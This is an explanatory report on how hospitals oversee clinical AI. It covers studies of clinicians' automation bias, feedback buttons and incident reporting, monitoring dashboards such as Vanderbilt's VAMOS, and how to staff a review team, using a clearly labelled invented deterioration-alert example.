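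University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the other 2023 experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues. The team recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. A model that worked normally raised it by 2.9 percentage points, but models the team had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%.

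Newer studies have found the same problem with language models. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation and edited them before "sending" them. Four drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

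- a misspelt medication name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that blamed a stomach bug for a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the errors. Only one of the 20 caught all four, and only five caught the one involving ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts. Since everyone worked from a draft, the study can't show how many would have made the same mistakes in replies they wrote themselves.

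Some physicians edited a draft but left its error in, so a hospital can't treat an edit as proof of careful checking. At least 13 physicians missed each error, but only seven to nine sent that draft unchanged. At least four must therefore have edited the draft without correcting the error.

A randomised trial in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. The 44 participants came from several medical institutions in Pakistan, and all had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received correct recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

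The group with correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with some wrong advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, the loss in those cases would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group used the recommendations, although they didn't have to. The study had no group without AI, so part of the difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the effect of bad advice. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

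Better models may make clinicians less watchful. Biro and colleagues suggested that physicians in their study may have paid less attention because most of the drafts were fine, as people become more complacent when a tool is more reliable. Patients could still be safer overall. At the error rates in that study, about 148 of every 1,000 drafts would go out with a serious error. If a better model made errors in 1% of drafts, no more than 10 of every 1,000 would go out with one, even if physicians caught none of them. But physicians would report almost none of those 10 errors to the hospital.

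### Whether a different display helps

Jabbour and colleagues tested the usual proposal, which is to show clinicians why the AI gave its answer, and found no clear benefit. About half the participants saw explanations that marked the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. Some of these should have been obvious warnings, because they showed the model using irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. The biased models lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 points without. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

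*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats for a language model's advice on radiology cases. Written step-by-step reasoning raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI, and by 7.2% compared with the model's standard answer without an explanation. It also did better than a differential diagnosis, the list of possible conditions that doctors normally use. According to the trade report *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, the list made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

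One possible reason for the difference is that a doctor can check each step of an argument against the patient's images and history, but can't tell from a highlighted patch on an X-ray why the patch matters. However, the study used written cases in a controlled setting, and a busy doctor may not read the steps. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which is a reason to provide clickable citations like those in Duke's Scout.

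Another approach is to show users how confident the system is. Dratsch suggested this in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which the display combined ChatGPT's general accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Such a signal can help only if it is usually low when the answer is wrong. The networks in Stanford's ensemble sometimes all agreed on a wrong answer, and a green signal on those scans would have discouraged the checking they needed.

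### How far a hospital can rely on vigilance

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argued in 2024 that clinicians' vigilance is a weak safeguard against AI errors. The experiments support them, since doctors missed serious errors even in simulations, where they had no other patients. Careful checking also conflicts with the purpose of many of these tools. Hospitals buy drafting software to save time, and a physician who reread the whole record before approving each draft would lose much of the time saved.

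Clinicians know things that no statistic contains. A nurse can see that a patient is breathing comfortably, whatever the monitor shows, and a doctor may remember a conversation that nobody wrote down. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that clinicians may not be a "backstop" against flawed AI but can play an essential role in understanding its limitations (quoted in Physician's Weekly, 2023).

In *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel describe a chatbot they built into the record system of Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. One doctor reported that the chatbot had invented a statement that the team was considering palliative care. The statement was not in the notes, but the doctor added that it was true. Checking the summary against the record would have shown that the claim was unsupported,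 but only someone involved in the patient's care could have known that the record was incomplete. Another user noticed that the chatbot seemed to have imaging reports but no pathology reports. The developers traced an omission of this kind to pathology results that their software had not indexed correctly.

Both positions can be right, because noticing something odd about a few patients is much easier than catching every error. A hospital can reasonably expect clinicians to notice such oddities, but it should not make them the only protection against an error that could kill someone, especially if software could check for it. For instance, a drug dictionary would catch many misspelt medication names, and a simple rule could send any message that mentions chest pain or breathlessness straight to a nurse.

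To learn from what clinicians notice, a hospital has to record it. Most of this information arrives through overrides, feedback buttons and incident reports.

### Overrides

An override is a clinician's decision not to follow the AI's output, such as dismissing an alert, rejecting a suggested diagnosis or deleting a draft. The software can log overrides automatically, so the hospital gets a lot of data without anyone filling in a form. The log records what the clinician did but usually not why.

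Suppose nurses dismiss 100 of the invented alert's 200 flags in a month, and someone later finds out the reasons.

| Reason for dismissing the flag | Flags | Patients who then deteriorated | What the hospital might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse judged the patient stable | 50 | 4 | The alert's inputs or threshold |
| A doctor was already treating the patient | 30 | 12 | Repeat alerts for patients under treatment |
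| The shift was too busy to check | 20 | 6 | Staffing, or who receives the alert |
| Total | 100 | 22 | |

An analyst who counted all 100 overrides as wrong alerts would be mistaken about 22 of them, because those patients did deteriorate. The analyst would also miss 62 false alerts that the nurses followed. The hospital could then raise the alert threshold because of the 100 overrides, even though half of them had nothing to do with the alerts' accuracy.

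Clinicians may also reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper from radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. Sometimes nobody has considered the output at all. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed how 75 healthcare professionals in New York used AI drafts of replies to patients, and put overall use at 19.4%. But the system wrote a draft for every message, and 80% of messages got no reply. When a patient only wrote "thank you", an unused draft is not evidence of how good the draft was. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%, so a hospital can still learn from the figure by comparing it before and after a change.

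A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the alert is usually right or that nurses have stopped questioning it. The hospital can get some idea of which by charting overrides next to PPV. If PPV falls from 30% to 20% and nurses override no more alerts than before, they are probably following more wrong ones. If they override many more, they may have noticed the problem before the data scientist did.

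A one-click list of reasons for dismissals would make the log much more useful. The list should be short and match what happens on the ward, with options such as "already being treated", "readings look wrong" and "no time to check". Hurried staff may still choose whichever option comes first, so someone should compare a few dismissals with the patients' records each month.

Nurses can only dismiss alerts they receive, so no list of override reasons can capture the deteriorating patients an alert misses. The invented alert's 40 misses a month therefore don't appear in the override log.

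### Feedback buttons

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record an opinion about a particular output, so they give more direct evidence than an override. Joyce and colleagues suggest them as a quick way to raise concerns about outputs that look inaccurate or strange. But clinicians have to choose to press them, and the Brussels hospital found that they rarely did.

The hospital first tested its chatbot for a month with 28 senior physicians from nine specialties, then opened it to all its physicians, nurses and students. Users could give a thumbs up or down, then choose a reason from a list and add a comment.

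| | One-month pilot | 8 May to 13 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 | 1,028 |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Thumbs up | 25 | 90 |
| Thumbs down | 22 | 100 |
| Share of answers rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |

After the launch, the hospital received about 19 complaints a month, slightly fewer than in the pilot, although people were having about six times as many conversations. Complaints fell from 4.6 to 0.7 per 100 conversations, but praise fell even more, from 5.2 to 0.6. People had mostly stopped rating answers, so the drop in complaints doesn't show that the chatbot improved. The users whom Unell and colleagues studied also rarely rated answers.

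Griot and colleagues think the pilot's rate was higher partly because its participants were volunteers who knew the team was studying them. They also give several reasons why even the volunteers left most answers unrated. Clinicians on a busy ward had little time, and the chatbot didn't make them respond. They had no reason to click when an answer was good enough, and each extra step, such as choosing a reason, put more people off.

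The ratings they did give were sometimes misleading, so software that only counted thumbs would have misclassified some answers. One user gave a thumbs up but commented that the chatbot had failed to reproduce the details of an eye operation. Another marked an answer as accurate but explained that its advice on bone density did not apply to a patient taking tamoxifen. Some users gave a thumbs down for problems unrelated to medical accuracy, such as an answer in Spanish or no answer after three minutes.

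The comments were more useful than the votes, but the pilot produced only 18, 13 of them with a thumbs down. Omissions by the chatbot were the most common complaint, accounting for six of the 16 with a stated reason. That is encouraging because reviewers have trouble finding omissions, but users can report one only if they already know the missing fact. A doctor who opens a summary because she has never met the patient is the least likely to notice that it leaves out a blood thinner.

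A lack of feedback is even harder to interpret. The physicians used the chatbot to write notes in 73 of the pilot's conversations and left no feedback on any of them. The notes may have been fine, the physicians may have corrected errors while editing, or they may have missed the errors, as most physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did.

Griot and colleagues recommend a simpler rating form, prompts for short positive comments, and logs of indirect signs such as how soon a user asks the next question. They doubt that user ratings alone are enough to monitor a system in routine use, and suggest adding random samples of conversations and automated checks for unsafe answers. A hospital without the staff for all of this could still read every comment, because even 100 complaints in five months is about five a week.

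### Incident reports and Duke's AI flag

Hospitals already have systems for reporting incidents such as falls, drug errors and near misses. Staff can use them to describe a problem that developed over several hours and involved several people, which they can't do with a feedback button on a single AI answer. They can also report a failure that produced no output, such as an alert that never fired. But incident reports take longer to write, and staff are more likely to file one when a patient has come to harm.

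AI makes reporting harder because the person writing the report may not know it was involved. Joyce and colleagues warn that staff may fail to report AI-related events or blame them on something else. Patients and families often notice harm early, but much clinical AI is invisible to them. A patient who gets a dangerous reply to a message, not knowing that software drafted it, will probably complain about the doctor.

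Duke Health has added an AI flag to its existing incident reporting system. When a report is flagged, an AI clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual safety review. They work with the tool's clinical owner and model owner to find the cause. The clinical reviewer records how severe the event was, what caused it and whether it could have harmed someone, even if it didn't. The two owners then make the necessary changes, and serious events go to the leaders of AI governance.

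Concerns that are not safety events, such as an awkward screen or a tool that doesn't fit the way people work, go into a central list of issues. Dashboards track issues and safety events by tool, place and severity, with counts adjusted so that leaders can compare them. This arrangement is sensible because the nurse only has to report what happened, and people with the right knowledge investigate. But Joyce and colleagues' description comes partly from Duke's own AI governance programme, and it gives no figures on how many events the flag has caught.

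The flag works only if someone thinks to use it. If the invented alert misses a deteriorating patient, the nurse may report "late transfer to intensive care" and leave the flag blank because she saw no alert. The hospital can reduce this problem by having software check every incident report against its AI logs. The software would send the AI reviewer every report about a patient the alert had scored in the previous 24 hours, flagged or not. The reviewer would have to dismiss many reports about falls and lost belongings, but would also see some of the alert's misses.

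Counts of incident reports need the same caution as ratings. Suppose staff on one ward send eight reports for every 1,000 flags and staff on another send one. The second ward may have fewer problems, or its staff may have given up reporting them. Visiting that ward would be a better response than praising its low count.

### From 140 false alerts to five reports

In a normal month, the hypothetical alert flags 140 patients who do not deteriorate. If nurses recognise one in three of these false alerts at the time and report one in ten of those they recognise, they recognise about 47 and report about five. The hospital can count false alerts and calculate PPV from patients' outcomes, but it needs the nurses' reports to find out why the alerts are wrong.

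| False alerts in one month | Now | Nurses recognise twice as many | Nurses report four times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Recognised | 47 | 93 | 47 |
| Reported | 5 | 9 | 19 |

Reporting has more room for improvement than recognition. The monitoring staff would receive 14 reports if nurses recognised every false alert but still reported only one in ten, and 47 if nurses recognised no more than they do now but reported every one they recognised.

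It is also likely to take less staff time. If better recognition took ten extra minutes of checking for each of the 200 flags, it would use about 33 hours of nurses' time a month. A ten-second click for each of the 47 false alerts they already recognise would take about eight minutes a month, though the screen would have to be changed once. Experience in Brussels suggests that adding an optional button won't be enough. It would be better to ask the question at a step nurses already have to complete, such as closing an alert.

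Asking after every alert could lead nurses to click anything to make the question disappear. The hospital could instead ask about a random half of the alerts. That would cover about 70 false alerts, of which nurses would recognise about 23. If nine in ten answered, the staff would receive about 21 reports. They would also know how many times they had asked, so they could tell whether a fall in reports came from fewer problems or fewer replies.

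Somebody then has to read the reports and tell the nurses what happened as a result, which takes a few minutes per report. Nurses who never hear back may see little reason to keep answering.

Even a low reporting rate can reveal a fault that affects many patients. At present, each false alert has a one in 30 chance of leading to a report. If a fault causes five false alerts, the chance that nobody reports any of them is 84%. If it causes 100, the chance falls to about 3%. Rare faults that could do serious harm therefore need other checks, such as case review, even if every nurse knows how to report a problem.

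The faulty bedside monitors in March caused frequent errors, raising the number of false alerts on the two surgical wards from about 28 a month to 128. Reports from those wards would have gone from about one a month to about one a week, or to about four a week if clinicians had reported four times as many of the false alerts. Daily input tests would probably have detected the change even sooner, but they could not have explained it. A nurse who reported that her own count of a patient's breaths didn't match the monitor would have told the data scientist where to look.

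## Designing the screens that monitoring staff use

A monitoring screen can put all the evidence about a problem in one place. A nurse's report that a monitor is overcounting breaths is most useful to someone who can see the other evidence next to it. At the invented hospital in March, the interface analyst kept the log that recorded the monitor update, the data scientist had the PPV of 20%, and nurses' reports went into the incident system.

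This screen is for monitoring staff, not the nurses and doctors who receive the alerts. Monitoring staff need to see which of the hospital's AI systems needs attention, judge whether a change is real, find the patients it affects, and record who is dealing with it. Control charts help them judge a change, but staff who have only charts must look elsewhere for the patients' records and the name of the person dealing with the change.

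### VAMOS at Vanderbilt

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee designed its screens with the people who would use them. Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*, describe how they developed the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System (VAMOS) to monitor AI across the health system.

The team began with nine participatory design sessions, in which clinicians, leaders and technical experts helped create early prototypes. Once it had a working version, it held eight interviews to get feedback, analysed them with a rapid qualitative method and revised the design. Reviewers from several disciplines then did a heuristic evaluation, checking the interface against established rules of good design.

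These methods tend to catch different problems. In a design session, a lead nurse might explain that she needs to know which patients an alert missed. When she tries the prototype, she may be unable to find the list of those patients. She might never mention that the screen looks the same when its data are a week old. A heuristic evaluator would probably notice, because a standard rule is that a system should always show users its current state.

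The process led to a dashboard for monitoring performance, "accordion" summaries that expand when clicked, and a separate page for each model. At a hospital with 40 AI systems, a medical director could scan 40 rows on the dashboard and expand the one for the deterioration alert to see that its PPV had fallen. The data scientist could then open the alert's page to compare breathing rates across wards.

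The dashboard row has to combine several measures into one status, which can hide a fault. If the invented alert passes six of its seven measures and badly fails the other, an average would make it look healthy. Showing the status of the worst measure is safer, although more rows will then be flagged.

Salwei and colleagues also drew up general design guidelines for monitoring AI throughout its life. The preprint of their study, *Human-Centered Design of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Monitoring System*, singles out the difficulty of supporting teams spread across the organisation. Health system leaders, clinical experts and technical staff all help respond when an algorithm deteriorates, but they rarely work in the same room.

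The faulty bedside monitors involved at least four people in different departments. The data scientist could not visit the wards at night, and the lead nurse had no reason to open a page of input distributions. They need different views, but each view has to use the same figures, because a meeting can easily go wrong if one person's PPV covers March and another's covers the past 30 days. They also need a shared record of what each has checked. Since the lead nurse may go weeks without opening the screen, the software has to message her when she needs to act.

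Even a dashboard that works well may not lead anyone to act, a problem that Susannah Rose of the VAMOS team describes in an account published by DiMe. Vanderbilt addresses this by setting out workflows and accountability for investigating anomalies. The cause of an anomaly could be anything from a flaw in the model to a person misusing it.

Vanderbilt is also developing a separate system, V-CARES, to evaluate the outputs of medical language models. A separate system makes sense because a tool that writes summaries has no PPV to chart, so its page would have to center on samples of text that people or software have reviewed. But with two systems, someone has to make sure that every AI tool appears in one of them.

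### Sharing VAMOS with other hospitals

By 2026, Vanderbilt had renamed the platform the Vigilant AI Monitoring Operations System, keeping the initials, and licensed it out of the university as the basis for an open-source collaborative. Peter Embí showed the current version in an April talk, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*. His slide listed UCSF, Oregon Health & Science University and Mass General Brigham among the health systems involved.

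In VAMOS, staff can set performance and safety limits for each measure, including accuracy, precision, drift, fairness and how clinicians respond to alerts. Users can open a model to see current information and choose non-default measures. Embí's screenshot included Cornelius, Vanderbilt's model for predicting readmissions. Embí called VAMOS "clearly at a 1.0 version". The team also wants it to gather feedback from clinicians and support a range of responses, from investigating a cause to updating or pausing the algorithm.

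Letting users choose their own measures makes false alarms more likely. Someone who checks ten independent measures, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 40% chance of finding at least one that looks wrong even when the model is fine. Staff should treat a change in any measure outside the monitoring plan only as a reason to investigate further.

The collaborative could help most with small groups of patients. Embí's example was a hospital that runs the same algorithm as Vanderbilt but has a larger Hispanic population, so it notices a problem first. The invented hospital flags only about 20 patients a month who speak little English, too few for a useful monthly limit. Five similar hospitals would together have about 100 such flags a month, enough to set a lower limit of about 16% if PPV is normally 30%. If the alert stopped working for these patients at all five hospitals and PPV fell to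 10%, the combined chart would probably show it in the first month.

A fault at one hospital would be much harder to see. If PPV fell to 10% there and stayed at 30% at the other four, the combined figure would be 26%, well inside the limits. Each hospital would still have to watch its own figures over a longer period.

To combine figures, hospitals must also agree on definitions. If one counts every emergency call as a deterioration and another counts only transfers to intensive care, their PPVs will differ even if the alert works equally well in both. The collaborative is working on standard metrics, with help from HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data.

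### Following patients from the flag to treatment

A dashboard that mainly tracks a model's accuracy can miss failures that occur after the model produces its output. *Dashboarding to Monitor Machine-Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Interventions* (2024) describes a dashboard designed to cover the steps between the model's output and what happens to patients. The dashboard is part of a fall-prevention project whose tool screens older adults in the emergency department for their risk of falling after they go home. Hekman, Cochran and colleagues (2023) set out the plan for testing that tool in *Effectiveness of an Emergency Department–Based Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support Tool*.

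The dashboard combines control charts with alluvial charts, a type of flow diagram. An alluvial chart shows patients as streams that split at each step of care, and the width of each stream represents the number of patients in it. A similar chart for the invented alert could use these figures:

| Flagged patients, one month | Normal | With a paging fault |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Nurse or doctor saw the patient within 30 minutes | 160 | 160 |
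| Nurse then paged the on-call doctor | 80 | 80 |
| On-call doctor came within an hour | 70 | 30 |

The alert is flagging the usual patients and nurses are reaching 80% of them on time, so it passes both the performance measures and the plan's measure of response. But the stream narrows sharply after the nurse pages the doctor, so staff know to check the paging system before investigating the model.

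A flow diagram of one month helps staff find the weak step, but it doesn't show whether the narrowing is new, since doctors at this hospital may always have been slow to come. Staff can judge that from a control chart of that single step, which would show that doctors normally come within the hour for about 88% of pages and that 38% is far below the lower limit.

If the diagram begins with the 200 flagged patients, it leaves out the 40 who deteriorate without a flag. Starting with all 2,000 inpatients would include them, but in a stream only 2% as wide as the whole, which is easy to overlook. A separate count of missed patients would be clearer.

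According to the 2024 paper, both building the dashboard and using it revealed parts of the falls project that needed improvement. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from working out how patients move through the emergency department. A hospital without the staff to build a dashboard could still learn something by drawing the steps on paper and counting the patients at each one for a month. The paper is a case report and has no comparison with a team that used this simpler method.

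### Prototypes for keeping track of models

Monitoring staff also need to know which version of a model is running and who changed it. In *A Graphical Toolkit for Longitudinal Dataset Maintenance and Predictive Model Training*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2022) designed two prototypes for this purpose in Rhode Island, both of them screen mock-ups. One covered building a new model, and the other covered maintaining live models for several months.

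The design includes a central log of events and lets users choose which events to be notified about. It also keeps earlier versions of each model and of the definitions of its inputs and outcomes, so staff can see what changed and restore an earlier version if necessary. At Mayo Clinic, Faust and colleagues had to assemble their published list of Control Tower's errors from old emails between IT staff and data scientists. A permanent log would have saved that work and let new team members check whether a fault had happened before.

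Two other features of the design could cause trouble in monitoring. The system automatically builds a new version of the model when new data arrive, so if laboratory codes have changed, the new version will learn from records in which results are wrongly missing. Bai and colleagues require clinical sign-off before anyone uses a model in care, so whoever signs would need to see that the inputs had changed. The system also accepts only data without patients' identities. This protects privacy, but staff who discovered a fault would need another way to find the patients it had affected.

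Six people tried the prototypes: two chief information officers, two health researchers and two health informaticians, who build and check models. On average, they completed 71% of the tasks without help. Four of the six sessions also produced a score on the System Usability Scale, a short questionnaire about how easy software is to use. The average score was 75.8 out of 100, which counts as "good", compared with a reported average of 67.6 for business software.

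The average obscures the difficulty users had with tasks that matter for monitoring. The hardest tasks were finding the page of events, using the dashboard's charts and configuring the connections to other software. Someone who can't find that page won't learn that an engineer updated the monitors on 1 March. Users also asked for more sophisticated charts than a summary score over time, even though the existing charts were difficult to use without guidance. Bai and colleagues revised the design in response, but the scores are for the original version.

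One way to resolve that conflict is to design for the people who will do the checking. Control Tower's screen suits the data scientists who use it. Its opening page shows the daily spread of risk scores for the past two weeks on both an ordinary and a logarithmic scale, because most patients' scores are close to zero. Many ward managers would struggle to read that. Faust and colleagues suggest that if another group takes over the monitoring, the modelling team could give that group control charts with limits that show how much drift is tolerable.

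The order of the pages also matters. Control Tower puts the daily number of predictions on the last of its five tabs, although this count is a quick check for the technical faults that make up most of its published errors. A hospital with similar faults could reasonably put the count on the opening page.

### Whether a better screen finds more failures

No published study appears to have measured whether a monitoring screen helps hospital staff find more AI failures or find them sooner. The VAMOS and Rhode Island projects showed what their users wanted, and the Rhode Island tests also measured what people could operate.

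A few testers are enough to find common design flaws. If a flaw confuses one user in three, there is a 91% chance that it will confuse at least one of six testers. The chance is only 26% for a flaw that confuses one user in 20. Bai and colleagues had two testers from each group, so a flaw that confused a third of informaticians and nobody else would have had a 44% chance of confusing neither informatician.

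A screen that everyone can operate may still lead people to the wrong conclusion. A single green light for each AI system would probably get a high usability score because it is very easy to use, but it could stay green while the system's alert failed on two wards.

The closest thing to evidence from daily use comes from Mayo Clinic. Control Tower's monitoring platform showed a fall in recorded troponin tests, which staff traced to a new laboratory code. A screen can therefore help people find a real fault. However, Faust and colleagues had no comparison group, and an automatic message about the same input might have worked as well or better.

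Drug safety, the field that gave algorithmovigilance its name, hasn't settled the question either. *Design Principles for Interactive Dashboards in Drug Safety Surveillance* describes the evidence there as thin and mostly about technical implementation, with little systematic testing of designs with users. It also notes that non-specialists have trouble navigating and interpreting the FDA's public dashboard of adverse event reports.

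Researchers could use stored data to test monitoring screens for clinical AI without waiting for new faults. Two groups of staff would review the same months of data on different screens, with known faults in some of the months. Researchers would then compare how many faults each group found, how long it took and how many false alarms it raised. Until someone does this, hospitals have to design screens by working out which mistakes each part should prevent.

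### A screen for the invented alert

On 2 April, the data scientist at the invented hospital opens the deterioration alert's page to review March. The page has ten parts.

| Part of the screen | What it shows | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the data | Scores and outcomes up to 31 March | Trusting a page that has stopped updating |
| Patients scored | 2,000 of 2,000 inpatients | Overlooking patients who never got a score |
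| PPV with its counts | 60 of 300 (20%); normally 60 of 200 (30%) | Misreading the reason for a fall |
| Limits | Lower limit for chance 22%; plan's action threshold 20% | Investigating chance variation or dismissing a real fall |
| Software changes | A line at 1 March: monitors updated on both surgical wards | Retraining the model when its inputs are wrong |
| Wards | Surgical wards 12 of 140 (9%); all others 48 of 160 (30%) | Pausing the alert where it still works |
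| Patient groups | Patients who speak little English: 71 of 245 over the past year (29%); "too few flags to judge by month" | Taking the lack of a monthly alarm as proof that the alert works for them |
| Staff reports | Four from the surgical wards; normally one | Overlooking what nurses have already noticed |
| Patient list | The flagged patients, with the readings behind each flag | Correcting the software without checking on the patients |
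| Owner and next step | The data scientist's name, her deputy's name and the deadline for starting the checks | Assuming that someone else is dealing with it |

The counts help separate the possible causes of a fall in PPV. Early treatment would have reduced the number of correct flags, but March had the usual 60, so the data scientist can go straight to asking why there were 100 extra flags.

The chart has separate lines for the chance limit and the action threshold because a PPV that is unlikely to be due to chance does not always require an investigation. The chance limit changes with the number of flags, from about 20% in a normal month to 22% in March, while the action threshold stays at the level set in the plan. A PPV of 21% in March would have been unlikely to be due to chance but would not have required an investigation under the plan. With both lines on the chart, the data scientist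 can recognise such a result and note it for the next review.

The chart should include software changes on other wards and in the laboratory, even if they look irrelevant. If it showed only the monitor update, staff might blame that before checking anything else. The ward figures make the update a much more likely cause, because the fall occurred only on the two wards that had it.

The patient list gives authorised staff a link to each record. The data scientist would see from the list that the surgical patients' breathing rates were unusually high when the alert flagged them, and the lead nurse could use it to choose whom to visit. The list should also include patients who deteriorated without a flag, because a different fault could lower the scores of people who need help.

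A hospital-wide list needs only each system's status, worst measure and owner, because opening 40 pages with ten parts each at every check would take hours. The systems that could do the most harm should be at the top. A system with no recent data should turn grey instead of staying green.

Every status also needs a word beside its colour, because some people can't easily tell red from green and colours don't mean the same thing everywhere. In Control Tower's messages to clinicians, blue means that the tool is working normally, and green means that its layout has changed slightly. Yellow means they should use the scores at their own discretion, for example because the scores are a day old, and red means they should not use the tool. The monitoring screen should show the latest message sent to clinicians, so that staff don't wrongly assume clinicians know about a fault.

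When the data scientist accepts the task, the screen records the time. If nobody accepts it within two working days, the software notifies her deputy and then the committee that can withdraw the alert. Under the monitoring plan, only the senior nurse on duty can pause the alert on a ward, so the screen also records when the data scientist asked for a pause, which nurse she asked and what the nurse decided.

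## Choosing the review team and giving it authority

The screen for the invented alert lists a data scientist, her deputy and the nurse she asked for a pause. Those three can deal with many faults, but other hospital staff know things they don't. The hospital also needs a review team to interpret signals and decide whether to keep, change, pause or retire a system. Its members have to notice different things, and the hospital has to give them the authority to act on what they find.

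### What seven people would make of one signal

Suppose that on 1 June the invented hospital's laboratory starts filing lactate results under a new code. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and a high level can be an early sign of sepsis. Nobody enters the change in the alert's log. The alert still looks for the old code, finds no result and treats every patient's lactate as normal.

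| Invented example, one month | Normal | June |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 150 |
| Flagged and deteriorated | 60 | 30 |
| PPV | 30% | 20% |
| Deteriorated without a flag | 40 | 70 |

PPV has reached the plan's threshold, so the data scientist starts the checks. The total number of deteriorations is still 100, which makes early treatment an unlikely explanation. She could learn more by asking six other people, including a human factors specialist, who studies how people work with equipment and each other.

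| Person | What this person knows | What this person might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | The alert has received almost no lactate results since 1 June | Whether doctors have stopped ordering the test |
| IT analyst | The laboratory has a new code, and two other tools read the old one | Whether the gap has put patients at risk |
| Ward nurse | Staff are still taking the samples, and some now treat a quiet alert as good news | Whether other wards have the same problem |
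| Treating doctor | A patient with a high lactate and nearly normal vital signs can be very ill | How many such patients the alert has missed |
| Patient safety officer | Staff reported three late transfers to intensive care in June, without mentioning AI | What the transfers have in common |
| Human factors specialist | The ward screen looks the same whether a lactate result is normal or missing | Why the results are missing |
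| Patient's daughter | Her father was cold and confused for hours before anyone came | That software was supposed to warn the staff |

Any of the staff, working alone, could make a reasonable decision that left patients at risk. The data scientist might ask the vendor to retrain the model without lactate. The analyst could link the new code to the old one in an afternoon and close the ticket, and nobody would look for the 30 or so additional patients who deteriorated without a flag. If the staff pooled what they knew, they would also warn the wards, review those patients' care and change the screen to show when a result was missing.

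Nurses already do a lot of this work, often without anyone recording it as part of running the AI. One health system uses software to list patients whose heart failure may have reached an advanced stage. A nurse checks the list, contacts the patients' doctors and arranges specialist appointments. She has dismissed some suggestions that looked reasonable from the data. One patient had five hospital stays, but she knew that COVID-19 had caused them and that the patient had recovered. She also records the correct label for each patient, which the team uses to measure the model's performance. She would be valuable on a review team because she has seen most of the model's mistakes.

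A single clinician can't speak for a whole profession. When primary care doctors helped to design a tool that predicts which patients will drop out of treatment for depression, some were unsure what to do about a high-risk patient, while others would have brought in colleagues to follow up frequently. A team that consulted only one doctor would have missed this difference. Clinical experience also doesn't guarantee that someone will spot a clinical error. In one experiment, deliberately wrong antidepressant recommendations affected how accurately mental health clinicians chose treatments.

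### Mixed disciplines and mixed backgrounds

A team can be diverse in discipline, meaning its members' training and jobs, or in background, such as their age, race, first language, disability or experience of illness. A surgeon, a statistician and an engineer represent three disciplines, but all three could be men of 50 who grew up in the same town.

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, found that the literature generally recommends a governing body of data scientists, developers, clinicians, experts in ethics and law, and representatives of patients and the groups the AI is meant to serve. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, written from a nursing perspective, describes a similar mix. These recommendations don't establish that such a group finds more faults.

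Mixing disciplines helps when people from different disciplines miss different things. Suppose 50 faults arise in a year. Two nurses would each notice 30, but 27 of those would be the same, so together they would notice 33. A data scientist might notice only 20, but if the first nurse had missed 15 of those, the two of them would notice 45. The data scientist would notice fewer faults than the second nurse but add 15 to the first nurse's total instead of 3, because she misses different ones. For the same reason, using five networks in Stanford's ensemble did not help on scans that all five got wrong.

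IHI's *AI Monitoring* describes a real model that predicted readmission for heart failure. When data scientists evaluated it, its score for ranking patients was above the usual standard. The oversight committee, thinking about the staff who would have to respond to the model's flags, then asked how often it was right when it flagged someone as high-risk, and it was wrong most of the time. IHI doesn't say which members asked the question, so the example supports having a second group look at the results more than it supports any particular mix of professions.

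*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine* (2025) brought clinicians and engineers together to try to make language models fail, a practice called red teaming. The participants provoked unsafe, inaccurate and biased answers. This shows that a mixed group can find such failures, but not that it finds more than a group of clinicians would. The participants were also looking for failures, whereas a review team has to recognise them during routine work.

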